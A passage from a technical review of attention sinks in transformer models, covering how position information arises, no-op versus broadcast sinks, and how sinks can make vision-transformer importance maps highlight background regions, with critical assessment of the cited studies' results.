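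The idea that a model can count visible tokens is older than most work on sinks. *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information* (2022) proposed it after probes found that position information appeared over the first few layers of language models with no position encoding. The paper also predicted that a model with neither a causal mask nor a position encoding could not learn absolute position, because it would lack this cue. *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (2023) later proved that weights exist that let a causal model without position encoding recover absolute position in its first layer and use it to compute relative offsets in later layers. The proof doesn't show that training finds these weights.

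Besides counting, a model may also get position from the similarity between tokens' vectors. Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025), in *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*, point out that in causal models nearby tokens tend to have more similar vectors than distant ones, even before training. Averaging could produce this similarity. If attention is fairly even, token 100 averages over the same 100 tokens as token 99, plus itself, so their outputs are nearly the same. This pattern resembles the one that Mannes and colleagues measure in images.

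Some evidence suggests that a causal mask can't fully replace a position encoding. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained small networks to find a matching item among eight, where the match was always first or last. Networks with a causal mask and no position encoding learned to favour the first item but not the last, while those with RoPE or sinusoidal position vectors learned to favour both. These networks had only two attention layers, with no feed-forward network between them, so a deeper model may be able to get more position information from the mask.

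### How much absolute position reaches RoPE's scores?

Ruscio and colleagues tried to measure how much absolute position leaks into attention in RoPE models, and where it comes from. For each head, they first predict the score $\ell_{ij}$ from the offset alone, with a separate free number for every offset:

$$\ell_{ij} = f(i-j) + \varepsilon .$$

They then let the prediction also depend on $i$ and $j$ themselves. The leakage is the extra share of the variation in scores that this explains:

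$$\Delta R^2 = R^2_{\text{full}} - R^2_{\text{base}} .$$

If only the offset mattered, the leakage would be zero. The flexible baseline matters because RoPE's scores rise and fall with distance, so a straight line would fit them badly and make the leakage look larger than it is.

On average, absolute position explained an extra 1.4% to 1.8% of the variation in the three models compared. The effect was much larger at the start of a text, at 25% to 31% for the first five positions, and fell to about 3% by positions 12 to 24. The mask would be expected to produce this pattern, because a softmax denominator changes most when a token can attend to only a few others.

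To separate the mask's contribution, the team removed the causal mask from the trained models and measured again. They attribute whatever leakage is left to the residual stream and the rest to the mask:

$$\Delta R^2_{\text{with mask}} = \Delta R^2_{\text{mask}} + \Delta R^2_{\text{residual}}, \qquad \Delta R^2_{\text{residual}} = \Delta R^2_{\text{without mask}} .$$

They report the results in three ways, which give quite different shares for the mask.

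| Model | Leakage with mask | Leakage without mask | Mask's share overall | Mask's share, first five positions | Mask's share, average of layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.0143 | 0.0051 | 64% | 62% | 38% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.0153 | 0.0014 | 91% | 80% | 79% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.0182 | 0.0022 | 88% | 49% | 34% |

The overall figures and the layer figures can't both be right if they describe the same data. The overall share is a weighted average of the layers' shares, so it has to lie between the lowest and the highest. But in Llama, the mask's share is between 30% and 50% in every layer and 64% overall. The conflict is worse for Mistral, where the mask accounts for most of the leakage by one calculation and about a third by another. The mask's share is highest in Qwen by all three calculations, but the comparison between models supports little more than that.

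The split also depends on the assumption that the two contributions are additive. Removing the mask changes what every token attends to, and therefore the residual stream, so the measurement without the mask comes from a model working in a way it never did in training. The authors acknowledge that the assumption is approximate. To check it, they disabled RoPE in two ways and describe the resulting changes in leakage as nearly identical. That is true of Mistral, where leakage rose to 2.14 and 2.12 times the original, but not of Qwen, where it rose to 3.24 and 2.42 times. The check also leaves the mask in place, so it can't show much about what happens without it.

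A more basic problem is that the formula uses scores from before the softmax, so the mask's denominator can't change them within the same layer. It can only affect scores in later layers, by changing the outputs that reach them through the residual stream. On this definition, the mask and the residual stream are more like two steps of one process than two separate sources. The leakage is still good evidence that RoPE models don't treat all positions alike.

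To test how much the BOS token contributes, the team also replaced its initial vector in Llama-3.2-3B with that of a random token, with the mask removed. The leakage at the first five positions fell by about 40%. They explain this by saying that the first token's vector develops the same way in every text, but that is true only with the mask. Without it, the first token attends to the rest of the text, so the experiment doesn't test the explanation directly.

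### Do relative encodings prevent sinks?

None of this requires an attention sink, and position encoding is a poor predictor of whether a language model has one. The table gives the full results for the six small models that Gu and colleagues trained with different position encodings or none. ALiBi, one of the relative encodings, lowers each attention score in proportion to the distance between the two tokens.

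| Position encoding | Heads with a first-token sink | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.35% | 3.81 |
| Absolute, sines and cosines | 32.73% | 3.74 |
| Absolute, learned | 33.13% | 3.79 |
| Relative bias, T5 style | 35.53% | 5.45 |
| ALiBi | 20.78% | 3.71 |
| RoPE | 18.18% | 3.73 |

Apart from the T5-style model, sinks are more common with absolute encoding than with relative encoding. But the difference is about as large as the effect of a training setting unrelated to position. Doubling the RoPE model's learning rate raised its share from 18.18% to 32.23%. Relative encoding may therefore weaken sinks somewhat, but it doesn't prevent them.

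The T5-style model trained badly, so we can conclude little from its high share. T5 adds a learned bias for each range of offsets, but the formula in Gu and colleagues' paper adds the range's index instead. If their code did the same, it would have raised distant tokens' attention scores by up to 31, which would explain both the poor loss and the attention to the start of the text.

The encoding does change what the sink depends on. Gu and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL texts of one repeated token and swapped its first and fifth position vectors. The share of heads with a sink at the first token fell from 62.28% to 1.44%, and the fifth token became a sink in 57.63% of heads. A RoPE model has no position vectors to swap, but Kiya's team found that changing the rotation of the first token's key barely affected the sink in most of the models they tested.

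Wu and colleagues estimate how much each original token contributes to a later one by multiplying the attention matrices of successive layers. They prove that, with a causal mask and no position encoding, the first token's share approaches 100% as the number of layers grows. For example, if each token in a three-token sequence attends equally to itself and all earlier tokens, the first token contributes 33% to the third after one layer, 61% after two and 79% after three. Its share grows because the second token also passes on what it received from the first.

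Relative encodings work against this by favouring nearby tokens. For a penalty of $m$ per token of distance, as in ALiBi, the theory puts the strongest influence at a distance of about

$$x^* = \frac{t}{e^{m}-1},$$

where $t$ is the number of layers after the first. With $m=0.5$, that is 9 tokens back for $t=6$ and 18 tokens back for $t=12$. Extra layers therefore pull influence back towards the start. RoPE has a similar but weaker effect in the theory, which considers only its slowest rotations.

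The experiments support this only in part. Wu and colleagues measured how much better small networks did when the right answer came first rather than last. In six-layer networks without residual connections, the advantage was 10.6 points with no encoding, 4.4 with RoPE and 1.4 with the distance penalty. With residual connections, which real transformers have, the distance penalty reduced the advantage from 13.8 points to 8.7, but RoPE raised it to 43.6.

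The theory is also about the first token's influence, which can be large without a sink. In the example with three tokens, no token receives unusual attention in any layer, but the first still ends up with most of the influence. Wu and colleagues connect their result to sinks because both appear at positions that every later token can reach, directly or through other tokens. That may explain why the start of a text is a convenient place for a sink, but it doesn't explain why one head would put nearly all its attention there.

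### Do different encodings produce different kinds of sink?

In *What are you sinking?*, Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2025) propose that sinks act as reference points that help a model keep the directions of its vectors consistent, and they link the arrangement of these points to the position encoding. In their account, models with standard RoPE, such as Llama, have one dominant reference point at the start of the text. Models that they describe as using a rescaled RoPE, such as Qwen 2.5, have several weaker ones. BERT and XLM-RoBERTa, which use absolute encoding, have one at each end.

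They attribute the first arrangement to RoPE rotating the first token by an angle of zero, which they say gives it a computational advantage. This conflicts with how RoPE works, because adding ten to every position would rotate the first token by a large angle but leave all the attention scores unchanged.

Comparing the models can't isolate the effect of the encoding either. BERT and XLM-RoBERTa have no causal mask, and they put special tokens at both ends of the text, which would be natural places for two sinks under any encoding. Qwen 2.5, unlike Llama, has no BOS token.

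The evidence for several reference points in Qwen is also thin. By the paper's own count, Qwen2.5-7B has an average of 1.23 reference tokens, compared with 1.00 in Llama-3.2-3B. In their 2026 study, the same researchers found that the first token of Qwen-2.5-3B received essentially all the attention in its strongest head. Different versions and measures may explain some of the disagreement, but a model whose first token can attract that much attention isn't a clear example of distributed reference points. A much better test would be to train the same model several times with only the encoding changed, as Gu and colleagues did, and then record where the sinks appear.

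### What relative encoding removes

Relative encoding removes the position vector at the input and any sink that depends on a particular position vector, like the one in GPT-2. Absolute position can still enter the residual stream through the edge of the picture or the causal mask, and language models with relative encoding still have a first-token sink.

Position information and sinks also seem to be largely separate. When Ruscio and colleagues switched off the 52 heads in Llama-3.2-1B that attend most to the first token, the leakage of absolute position fell by 8%. It fell by 17% when they switched off 52 random heads. If the sink were the main source of the leakage, switching off the heads that attend most to the first token should have reduced it more.

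In ViTs with absolute position encodings, each patch has its own combination of the 20 or so row and column features, and no patch needs to hold information for the others. Position therefore isn't stored at a few fixed positions here either. To create a fixed sink, the model must also pick out one cell's position signal and direct attention to that cell.

For vision models, the claim that relative encoding prevents fixed sinks is plausible but mostly untested. The clearest fixed cells are in models with absolute encoding, and the high-norm tokens of Swin-S, which uses a relative bias, don't stay in one cell. However, Mannes and colleagues measured only position in their RoPE models, and did not look for sinks. Those models recognise the edge of the picture so reliably that nothing in the encoding would stop one from learning to use a corner as a sink. Averaging attention over many shifted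 images in DeiT-III and in the RoPE model with the same training recipe would test the claim directly.

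## Does a sink store information or discard attention?

A sink's attention weights show that many tokens attend to it, but not what they receive from it. They might receive almost nothing, if the sink has a near-zero value vector and only takes up attention that softmax forces them to assign somewhere. Or the sink might have an ordinary value vector, and then every token that attends to it receives much the same addition.

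Fesser and colleagues treat these as two mechanisms, the no-op sink and the broadcast sink, and find both in the same vision transformer. They distinguish the two by measuring the value vector and the head's output as well as the attention.

### A toy task for each mechanism

The team first trained tiny transformers on tasks where they knew what a sink would be for. The inputs were sequences of 32 random vectors. In the no-op task, a single attention head had to output zero for any vector on one side of a fixed plane and reproduce all the others, so it had to learn when to do nothing. In the runs they tested, the head learned to direct the attention of the tokens that needed a zero output to one token, whose value vector shrank almost to zero. Sinks formed fastest when about half the tokens needed a zero output. They also formed, though less strongly, when the head only had to shrink the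 vectors on that side of the plane.

In the broadcast task, a two-layer transformer had to keep each token's vector and add to it a rotated copy of the vector of the token that best matched a fixed direction. That token could be anywhere in the sequence, and its content was different every time. It also became a sink, but its value vector was about as long as those of the other tokens.

### How short a no-op sink's value must be

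A strong sink can only be a no-op if its value vector is short. Suppose that every token in some group gives the sink $s$ at least $1-\epsilon$ of its attention. Let $V$ be the length of the longest value vector in the head, and let $\delta$ be the longest output that we would still count as doing nothing. The output for token $i$ has two parts:

$$o_i = A_{is}v_s + \sum_{j\neq s}A_{ij}v_j .$$

The tokens other than the sink share at most $\epsilon$ of the attention, and none of their value vectors is longer than $V$, so the second part is at most $\epsilon V$ long. If the whole output is no longer than $\delta$, the first part can be at most $\delta+\epsilon V$ long, because the second part could not cancel any more than that. But the first part is at least $(1-\epsilon)$ times the length of $v_s$. Therefore

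$$\|v_s\| \le \frac{\delta+\epsilon V}{1-\epsilon}.$$

With $\delta=0.05$, $\epsilon=0.1$ and $V=5$, the limit is $0.55/0.9 \approx 0.61$, about an eighth of the longest value vector. If the sink gets 99% of the attention instead of 90%, the limit falls to 0.10. If it gets only half, the limit is 5.1, which is more than $V$ and so adds no constraint. A weak sink could have an ordinary value vector whose contribution the other tokens cancel.

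The head also has to choose when to use the sink. In a simplified version of the problem, the sink's score for token $i$ is

$$S_{is} = \frac{\lambda_i\,\sigma\,\gamma}{\sqrt{d_h}},$$

where $\lambda_i$ is how strongly the token shows the feature that calls for no update, $\sigma$ is how much the query and key matrices amplify that feature, and $\gamma$ is the length of the sink's vector. Training can raise the score through either $\sigma$ or $\gamma$, and Fesser and colleagues suggest that the second route may explain high-norm tokens. But because most models normalise the vector first, a high norm would have to help indirectly, by fixing the key's direction, as in the language models described above.

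### Why a broadcast update is close to rank one

When nearly all attention goes to $s$, each token's output is close to $A_{is}v_s$. If three tokens give the sink 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92 of their attention, they receive 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92 times the same vector. Stacking the outputs as the rows of a matrix gives

$$O \approx a_s v_s^{\top},$$

where $a_s$ lists the attention that each token gives to the sink. Every row is a multiple of one vector, which is what it means for a matrix to have rank one. The part left over in any row is at most $\epsilon V$ long.

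Real outputs are never exactly rank one, so Fesser and colleagues use the stable rank, the sum of the squared singular values divided by the square of the largest. Singular values of 10, 1 and 1 give a stable rank of 1.02, while three equal values give 3. They also consider the length of the value vector $v_s$, because if it is close to zero, the product above nearly vanishes and the rank depends on what the other tokens contribute.

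A rank-one update does not make the tokens themselves alike. If every token receives exactly the same vector, the differences between them do not change.

### Changing the value or removing the attention

These signatures are only correlations, so the team also intervened on trained toy models. They either replaced the sink's value vector and kept the attention weights unchanged, or removed all attention to the sink and rescaled the remaining weights to sum to one. The table gives the mean squared error on each task. For broadcast, it shows interventions on the second layer.

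| Change | Error, no-op task | Error, broadcast task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.019 | 0.048 |
| Set the sink's value to zero | 0.019 | 3.073 |
| Use the sink's value from another input | 0.019 | 1.949 |
| Use an ordinary token's value from another input | 0.500 | 2.013 |
| Remove attention to the sink | 0.144 | 2.269 |

In the no-op model, tokens that needed no update gave the sink 99.29% of their attention, while the others gave it 1.22%. The sink's value vector had a length of 0.063, compared with 7.872 for ordinary tokens. Setting it to zero made no difference. Replacing it with an ordinary value vector raised the error about 27-fold, so the attention to the sink was strong enough to pass on a large update. Removing the attention to the sink also did harm, because the tokens then mixed in ordinary values. We can learn little from swapping in another input's sink, because the designers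 used the same sink token in every input.

In the broadcast model, that swap is the most informative test. It moved the output towards the correct answer for the other input, reducing the error against that answer from 1.914 to 0.230. Swapping in an ordinary value from the other input changed the output by about as much, but this error was 2.123. The sink's value therefore held the specific content the model was passing on.

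The first layer of the same model also had a sink, which received 93% of the attention. Setting its value to zero raised the task error to 4.365, more than doing the same in the second layer. But replacing it with the sink's value from another input only lowered the error, measured against that other input's answer, from 1.914 to 1.868. A sink can therefore be essential to a computation without storing the input-specific information that determines the answer.

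### Both kinds in DINOv2-G

Fesser and colleagues then plotted every sink they detected in DINOv2-G by the length of its value vector and the stable rank of the update. The sinks formed two clusters. In the early and middle layers, their value vectors were less than 0.2 times the normal length, as expected of no-op sinks. The sinks in deeper layers matched the description of broadcast sinks, with value vectors of normal length and updates close to rank one. OpenAI's large CLIP model also had both kinds, as did the version of DINOv2-G with registers, where most register sinks were no-op sinks.

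The team repeated the interventions in pretrained vision transformers and measured how much the final patch vectors changed. For no-op sinks, the results matched those from the toy model. Setting the sink's value to zero or replacing it with the value of a sink from another image changed the vectors little, while inserting an ordinary value or removing the attention changed them much more.

For broadcast sinks, setting the value to zero or removing the attention changed the final vectors substantially, so the update matters to later layers. But replacing the value with that head's average sink value, or with the sink's value from another image, had much less effect than inserting an ordinary value. This suggests that in the tested heads, the shared update is largely the same for every image, more like a learned constant than a summary of the picture. This fits the earlier experiment in which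 averaging DINOv2-G's registers over 10,000 images left its ImageNet accuracy intact. However, these tests measured changes in patch vectors, and even small changes could affect a classifier's answer.

A token can hold information about the image and still be a no-op sink for a particular head. Probes that recover an image's class from a high-norm patch read the token's residual stream, while a head receives only what its value matrix extracts from that stream.

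Some rough arithmetic shows how. By the lengths given earlier for DINOv2-G, the image-specific part of a high-norm vector is roughly a tenth as long as the whole. If a head's value matrix ignores the large shared part, then after normalisation the value vector will be about a tenth as long as an ordinary one, well inside the no-op cluster. (The lengths come from the end of the model, and most of the no-op sinks are earlier, so this only shows that the two findings are compatible.)

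### Does a language model's sink hold the topic?

Ruscio and colleagues looked for content in the sinks of Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen-2.5-3B and Mistral-7B-v0.3. They took 64 Wikipedia extracts on four topics and trained a probe at each layer and position to predict the topic. At the strongest sinks, which were in Qwen, the probe was right 21.9% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The highest accuracies, up to 41.5%, came from positions in Mistral that received less than 1% of the attention. The team reports that probe accuracy at the strongest sinks was at or below chance in all three models, and concludes that sinks carry no decodable content.

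The conclusion is probably right for the first token, but the probes add little evidence for it. With a BOS token in front, the first token's vector is identical in every text, so no probe could learn the topic from it. Yet another table in the paper gives accuracies of 31% in Llama and 34% in Mistral at that position. These numbers must come from noise or from the choice of layer. With only 64 texts, the standard error is about five percentage points. The 41.5% is the best of thousands of combinations of layer and position, so it could also be partly luck.

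A sink later in the text is a fairer test because it can attend to earlier tokens. With the BOS token moved eight places later, the probe reached 37% in Llama and 34% in Mistral. Both scores are above chance but barely different from those at a position that can't contain the topic. These probes therefore don't settle whether sinks beyond the first token store information.

The BOS token has no content, but the heads that attend most to it still tend to write the same direction into the residual stream every time. Ruscio and colleagues compared each head's output at token 64 across texts. In Llama, the 10% of heads that attend most to the first token had an average cosine similarity of 0.66 between texts, against 0.14 for the 10% that attend least. In Mistral the figures were 0.49 and 0.06. Qwen, where the first token varies, showed no such gap. Cosine similarity ignores length, so these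 figures don't show whether the addition is large enough to matter. It may well be small in Llama 3 8B, where Gu and colleagues found that the first token's value vectors are unusually short.

### A constant value can still mark tokens

A broadcast sink that sends out the same vector in every input can still give the model information about the input, because which tokens receive the vector can vary. *Attention Sinks and Outlier Features* (Zhang, Khan and Papyan, 2025) describes a mechanism for this called "catch, tag, and release". A sink catches the attention of some tokens, its value vector adds the same tag to each of them, and later layers use the tag to find those tokens again.

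Their example is a two-layer transformer that must average only the numbers after a separator. The input vector is $(x,-1)$ for a number $x$ and $(0,-s)$ for the separator, where $s$ is very large. The first layer scores two tokens by the dot product of their vectors. For a number after the separator, the separator's score is therefore $s$, far higher than the score of any other number, so almost all of that number's attention goes to the separator.

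The first layer's value matrix erases the first coordinate and flips the sign of the second, so the separator's value is $(0,s)$. Adding it changes a later number from $(x,-1)$ to about $(x,s-1)$. The causal mask prevents numbers before the separator from attending to it, so they receive $(0,1)$ from one another and end up as $(x,0)$. The separator ends up near $(0,0)$. In the second layer, the last token attends equally to every token with a large second coordinate and ignores the rest. Given the sequence 3, 5, separator, 2, 4, the model tags 2 and 4 and outputs their average, 3.

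The separator's value is the same in every sequence, so swapping it with the value from another sequence would change nothing, even though the model can't do the task without it. Similarly, the small effect of swapping values between images in Fesser and colleagues' tests shows only that the image-specific information isn't in the value vector. Broadcast sinks may still be useful, and may even convey something about the image.

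The theorem shows that this mechanism is enough to compute the average. The proof starts from one particular choice of weights, so it doesn't establish the abstract's stronger claim that tasks like averaging "necessitate" the mechanism.

The evidence from a real model is suggestive but limited. In one early head of Phi-3 Medium, a language model, later tokens split their attention between two sinks. The head's outputs formed groups according to the sink, and similar groups were still visible in layer 17. The tags therefore last, but this doesn't show that the model uses them.

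Zhang and colleagues also used three compression methods to remove half the model's weights. The model gained more from extra examples in the prompt when the method preserved the sinks, as we would expect if tags help a model keep examples apart. But the methods also differ in other ways, which could explain the result.

The final version of the study, *Attention Sinks*, reports that probes can read meaning from the tags, such as whether a statement is true. This goes beyond the toy example, where the tag is a constant. Punctuation, which the study lists as a common sink, could plausibly carry such meaning because a full stop can attend to the sentence before it. The earlier version says that the first token's sink may still be a no-op and uses the tagging account to explain later sinks that depend on the text.

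Other work also suggests that sinks in language models are not all alike. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* finds that 11 model families have sinks that appear mainly in the middle layers, receive less attention than the BOS token and last for a varying number of layers. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* trains a classifier to detect false statements from the attention that sinks receive. Although its input contains only attention, the classifier relies more on sinks with long value vectors, which would not exist if every sink were a no-op.

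### Image summaries for a language model

The strongest evidence that sinks hold useful content comes from models that answer questions about pictures. In these models, a vision transformer encodes the image and passes its patch vectors to a language model. *To Sink or Not to Sink* (Luo, Fan and colleagues, 2026) studied the encoder's high-norm tokens, which it calls sinks. LLaVA-v1.5-7B typically has three to five per image. On average, the language model gave each one 1.13% of its attention, compared with 0.15% for an ordinary token. Sinks that arose inside the language model received 1.27%. Their largest values were in different coordinates from those of the encoder's sinks, so the two kinds are distinct.

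To find out what the encoder's sinks contain, the team passed image tokens through the language model with attention between them blocked, and recorded the words the model predicted from each token. For 300 pictures of cats and 300 of people, the model mostly predicted words for the main subject from the sinks, and far fewer such words from ordinary tokens.

The language model then received either the sinks alone or everything except the sinks, on 600 image-question pairs. With the sinks alone, it did well when the image was simple. Leaving the sinks out improved its answers to questions about details in complex images. These results fit the idea that the sinks hold a coarse summary, but the comparison doesn't show whether a few ordinary patches would work just as well on simple images.

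Luo and colleagues improved scores slightly by moving the encoder's sinks in front of the other image tokens. The language model's causal mask prevents tokens from attending to later ones, so this move lets all the other image tokens attend to the sinks. Across six models, it raised the average score on a set of general benchmarks by 0.02 to 0.42 points, and the score on MathVista, a test of mathematical reasoning with pictures, by 0.2 to 1.8 points. They also trained systems that process sinks and other tokens separately and then weight the two groups according to the question. The general average rose from 48.55 to 54.34 in one small model, but only from 56.55 to 56.59 in the LLaVA-7B model.

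### Removing sinks from image generators

If sinks stored information that a model needed, removing them should make its output worse. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers* tested this in Stable Diffusion 3 by blocking attention to the token that received the most attention in each head at each step of generation. It compared the resulting pictures for 553 prompts with pictures generated from the same prompts and starting noise without the blocking.

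The pictures matched their prompts as well as before. Blocking the top sink changed a standard score for the match between text and image by −0.0005 in layer 12 and by +0.0009 in layers 6, 12 and 18. Both confidence intervals included zero, and the study's threshold for a meaningful change was 0.002. Replacing the sinks' value vectors instead of blocking attention led to the same conclusion.

Blocking the sinks did change the pictures, about six times as much as blocking the same number of random tokens. Blocking the top five tokens in layer 12 also slightly lowered a score trained on human preferences. So these sinks influence which picture the model draws, but the model doesn't need them to draw what the prompt describes. The tests covered at most three layers, though, and the other layers may have supplied whatever was missing.

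Removing entire heads has less consistent effects. Li and colleagues found that disrupting the heads with the strongest sinks in image generators changed the results more, on average, than disrupting random heads or heads with weak sinks. Disrupting the sink positions sometimes had little effect. But *Analysis of Attention in Video Diffusion Transformers* (2025) reports that skipping the sink heads of Mochi, a video generator, had little impact. Removing a head also removes whatever it does for tokens that aren't attending to the sink, so these experiments can't show what the sink itself contributes.

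### Differences that could explain the results

The causal mask accounts for much of the disagreement. It prevents the first token of a language model from attending to later ones, so that token can only act as a no-op or pass on information about itself. Later tokens and image patches can also pass on information they have collected from others. Designers can still give a first token useful content. In Infinity-2B, an image generator with a causal mask, the first token represents the whole picture at its coarsest scale, and it was among the five strongest sinks in every head that Li and colleagues analysed.

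The studies also examined different vectors. Luo and colleagues gave the encoder's output vectors to a language model trained to use them, while Fesser and colleagues replaced the value vectors inside individual heads. A high-norm patch could therefore contribute little more than a constant to other patches in the encoder and still hold a summary that another model or a probe can use.

Sinks also differ greatly in strength. The most attended token in layer 12 of Stable Diffusion 3 received about 9.5% of the attention on average, so blocking it multiplies the other weights by only $1/(1-0.095)\approx 1.1$. In the no-op toy model, the sink received over 99% of the attention from the tokens that used it, and removing it multiplied their other weights by about 140. This difference could explain why removing the sink was harmless in the first case and damaging in the second, even if both sinks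 hold the same thing.

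## How can a region look important when it is not evidence?

An attention sink can make an importance map highlight the wrong region whether or not the sink stores anything. If the sink is empty, a map of attention weights highlights a patch that passes on almost nothing. If the sink holds content copied from another part of the image, even a map of what each token passes on will highlight the sink's patch instead of the content's source.

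### A worked example

Suppose a classifier's CLS token attends to four patches. One shows the object, two show ordinary background, and the fourth is a sink in the background. For simplicity, let each patch's value be a single number, the amount it would add to the correct class's score if it received all the attention. A patch's contribution is its attention times its value.

| Patch | Attention | Value if the sink is empty | Contribution | Value if the sink holds copied content | Contribution |
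|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 0.10 | 5 | 0.50 (78%) | 5 | 0.50 (11%) |
| Background | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 (8%) | 1 | 0.05 (1%) |
| Background | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 (8%) | 1 | 0.05 (1%) |
| Sink | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.04 (6%) | 5 | 4.00 (87%) |

When the sink is empty, it receives 80% of the attention in the map but supplies only about 6% of the score. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) made this point about language models and argued for looking at the size of the vector as well as the attention weight. It cites an earlier finding that BERT attends heavily to separator tokens, although changing that attention does not affect its predictions of hidden words.

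The example's value of 0.05 is at the low end for real models. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) compared the length of the first token's value vector with that of a typical one from the same head in five language models. The median ratio was between 0.05 and 0.30. If the sink's value in the example were 0.30, the sink would supply 29% of the score, far below 80% but no longer negligible.

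Even an empty sink makes the output smaller. Without it, the other three patches would share all the attention, and the score would be 3.0 instead of 0.64. The sink doesn't favour any of these patches, because their shares relative to one another are the same with or without it.

Now suppose the sink's value is 5, and that an earlier layer copied 90% of it from the object. A map of contributions gives the sink 4.00 of the total 4.60, or 87%. But 3.60 of that 4.00 came from the object, which also contributed 0.50 directly. The object therefore supplied 4.10, or about 89% of the total, while the sink patch's own pixels supplied 0.40, or about 9%.

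More generally, let $c_j$ be the contribution of token $j$, and let $f_{jk}$ be the fraction of it that came from the pixels of patch $k$. The contribution of those pixels is then

$$E_k = \sum_j f_{jk}\,c_j .$$

A token-level map shows $c_k$ at patch $k$. This equals $E_k$ for every patch if each token contains only information from its own patch. In a real network, the fractions are approximate because the layers are not linear. The map in the example correctly shows which token the CLS token read from, but it is wrong when laid over the photograph.

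The attention weights are the same in both cases, so the two look identical on an attention map. The value vectors differ, because an empty sink is a no-op sink and copied content requires a broadcast sink. But a broadcast sink may also have the same value in every image, and those in the heads that Fesser and colleagues tested mostly seem to. Such a sink could still get 87% on a map of contributions, although it would only add the same constant to the score whatever the picture.

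### Background patches that resemble the CLS token

Shi and colleagues argue that information about the object spreads into the background. Their argument starts with a score for how similar each patch's final vector is to the CLS vector. In a base-size ViT that they trained on labelled ImageNet photographs, most patches on the object had low scores, and most high-scoring patches were in the background.

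The transformer's highest-scoring patch was inside the object's bounding box in 42.7% of images, compared with 68.4% for ResNet, a convolutional network. The gap was smaller for OpenCLIP, with 39.8% for the transformer and 53.9% for the convolutional version. When the object is large, a patch picked at random would also land in the box fairly often, so the comparison with ResNet is more informative than the 42.7% alone, which doesn't show a preference for background.

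The team then masked patches in the input image and ran the classifier again. When they masked the highest-scoring patches first, accuracy did not fall even with more than half the image masked, and in one case it rose by 1.2%. When they masked the lowest-scoring patches first, accuracy fell by as much as 60%. The scores therefore ranked the patches in nearly the reverse order of their value as evidence.

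Masking the background pixels didn't lower the classifier's accuracy, so it evidently didn't need them. The small rise in accuracy suggests that these pixels misled the model in some images. Shi and colleagues say that this result corroborates the model's reliance on the background, but that is true only if "background" means the tokens at those positions.

However, the masking test doesn't show that the background tokens held copied information. A patch's similarity to the CLS token doesn't show which way information moved between them. The patch may have collected information that the CLS token later read, or both may have received the same information from a third token. In a classifier that reads only the CLS vector, the final patch vectors are computed too late to affect the answer, so a high score for those vectors can't show where the CLS token got its information.

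### The lazy aggregation hypothesis

Shi and colleagues call their explanation lazy aggregation. An ImageNet label describes the whole picture, so training doesn't identify which patches show the object. Global attention lets every patch collect information from every other patch, and background patches often outnumber those on the object. The easiest way to reduce the training loss may then be to spread information about the object into background patches, where the CLS token can gather it.

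The pattern was present from the start of training. The top patch was on the object in about 42% of images early on and 44% at the end, while classification accuracy rose steadily.

If global attention is part of the cause, restricting it should help. The team tested this in a small ViT by restricting attention to small windows of patches.

| Layers with window attention | ImageNet accuracy | Top patch on the object |
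|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 50.1% |
| 1, 5, 9 and 11 | 71.7% | 52.1% |
| All | 63.9% | 59.8% |

The top patch fell on the object more often, as the hypothesis predicts, but the classifier became less accurate. The lower accuracy probably doesn't explain the shift, because in the base-size ViT the share of top patches on the object barely changed as accuracy rose during training. The result is good evidence that long-range mixing contributes to the misleading scores. It is weaker evidence for the "lazy" part of the hypothesis, that models put object information in the background because this is easier to learn, since windows would keep any kind of information closer to its source.

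In another test, the team enlarged the patches from 16 to 28 pixels on a side, which reduced the proportion of background tokens by about 10%. The share of images with the top patch on the object rose from 44% to 52%, and accuracy fell from 62% to 55%. This also fits the hypothesis, but with a smaller share of the patches showing background, the top patch would land on the object more often by chance alone.

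### How general is the pattern?

Whether the background scores highest depends on the model and the scoring method. In *The Explainability Illusion*, Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026) applied each classifier's output head to its patch vectors, as if every patch were the CLS token. They then checked whether the correct class scored higher, on average, on the object's patches than on the background.

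| Model | Images in which the object scored higher |
|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 98.4% |
| DeiT-B/16 | 92.2% |
| DINOv2-L/14 | 63.5% |
| ViT-B/16, trained with sharpness-aware minimisation | 6.4% |
| CLIP-B/16 | 2.0% |
| DeiT-S/16 | 1.4% |

These results can be compatible with those of Shi and colleagues even for similar models, because the object can have the higher average while the single highest patch is in the background. But they make it hard to claim that background patches look most like the correct class in vision transformers in general, since base-size and small DeiT give nearly opposite results despite belonging to the same family.

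An importance map can also have its signs reversed, even without a sink or copied content. Suppose an object patch stores its evidence for the correct class as −2, and the value matrix multiplies it by −1. The CLS token receives +2, the same as it would from a patch that stored +2 with a multiplier of 1. The classifier gives the same answer in both cases, but a map made by decoding the patch directly will show the object as evidence against its own class.

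Schaffer and colleagues proved a version of this for a toy transformer with one attention layer. A whole family of weights produces identical class scores and makes the best possible predictions, but some of these weights give maps that favour the object and others give maps that favour the background. They all have the same loss, so minimising it doesn't determine which kind of map results. When the team trained small transformers on artificial images, runs that differed only in their random seed could also end up with opposite maps.

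The theorem doesn't explain why a particular real model has an inverted map. The team found that unusual vector lengths were not the cause in the real models they tested, which is a good reason not to assume that high-norm tokens cause every map that highlights the background.

Attention can also give a better ranking than similarity does. *A Saccade-inspired Approach to Image Classification using Vision Transformer Attention Maps* (2026) cites a finding that masking up to half of the tokens, starting with the least attended, barely changes a ViT's accuracy. Shi and colleagues, by contrast, could mask the top half of their similarity ranking without harm. Both results can be right because the rankings use different scores.

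### Sinks in models that answer questions about images

The clearest example of an empty sink comes from vision-language models. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (Zhang, Martin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten of them on questions about a small object in a large photograph. The box around the object covered 0.3% to 0.4% of the image tokens. The team called a token outside that box a visual sink if it received at least 100 times the attention it would get if the question's attention to the image were spread evenly over the image tokens.

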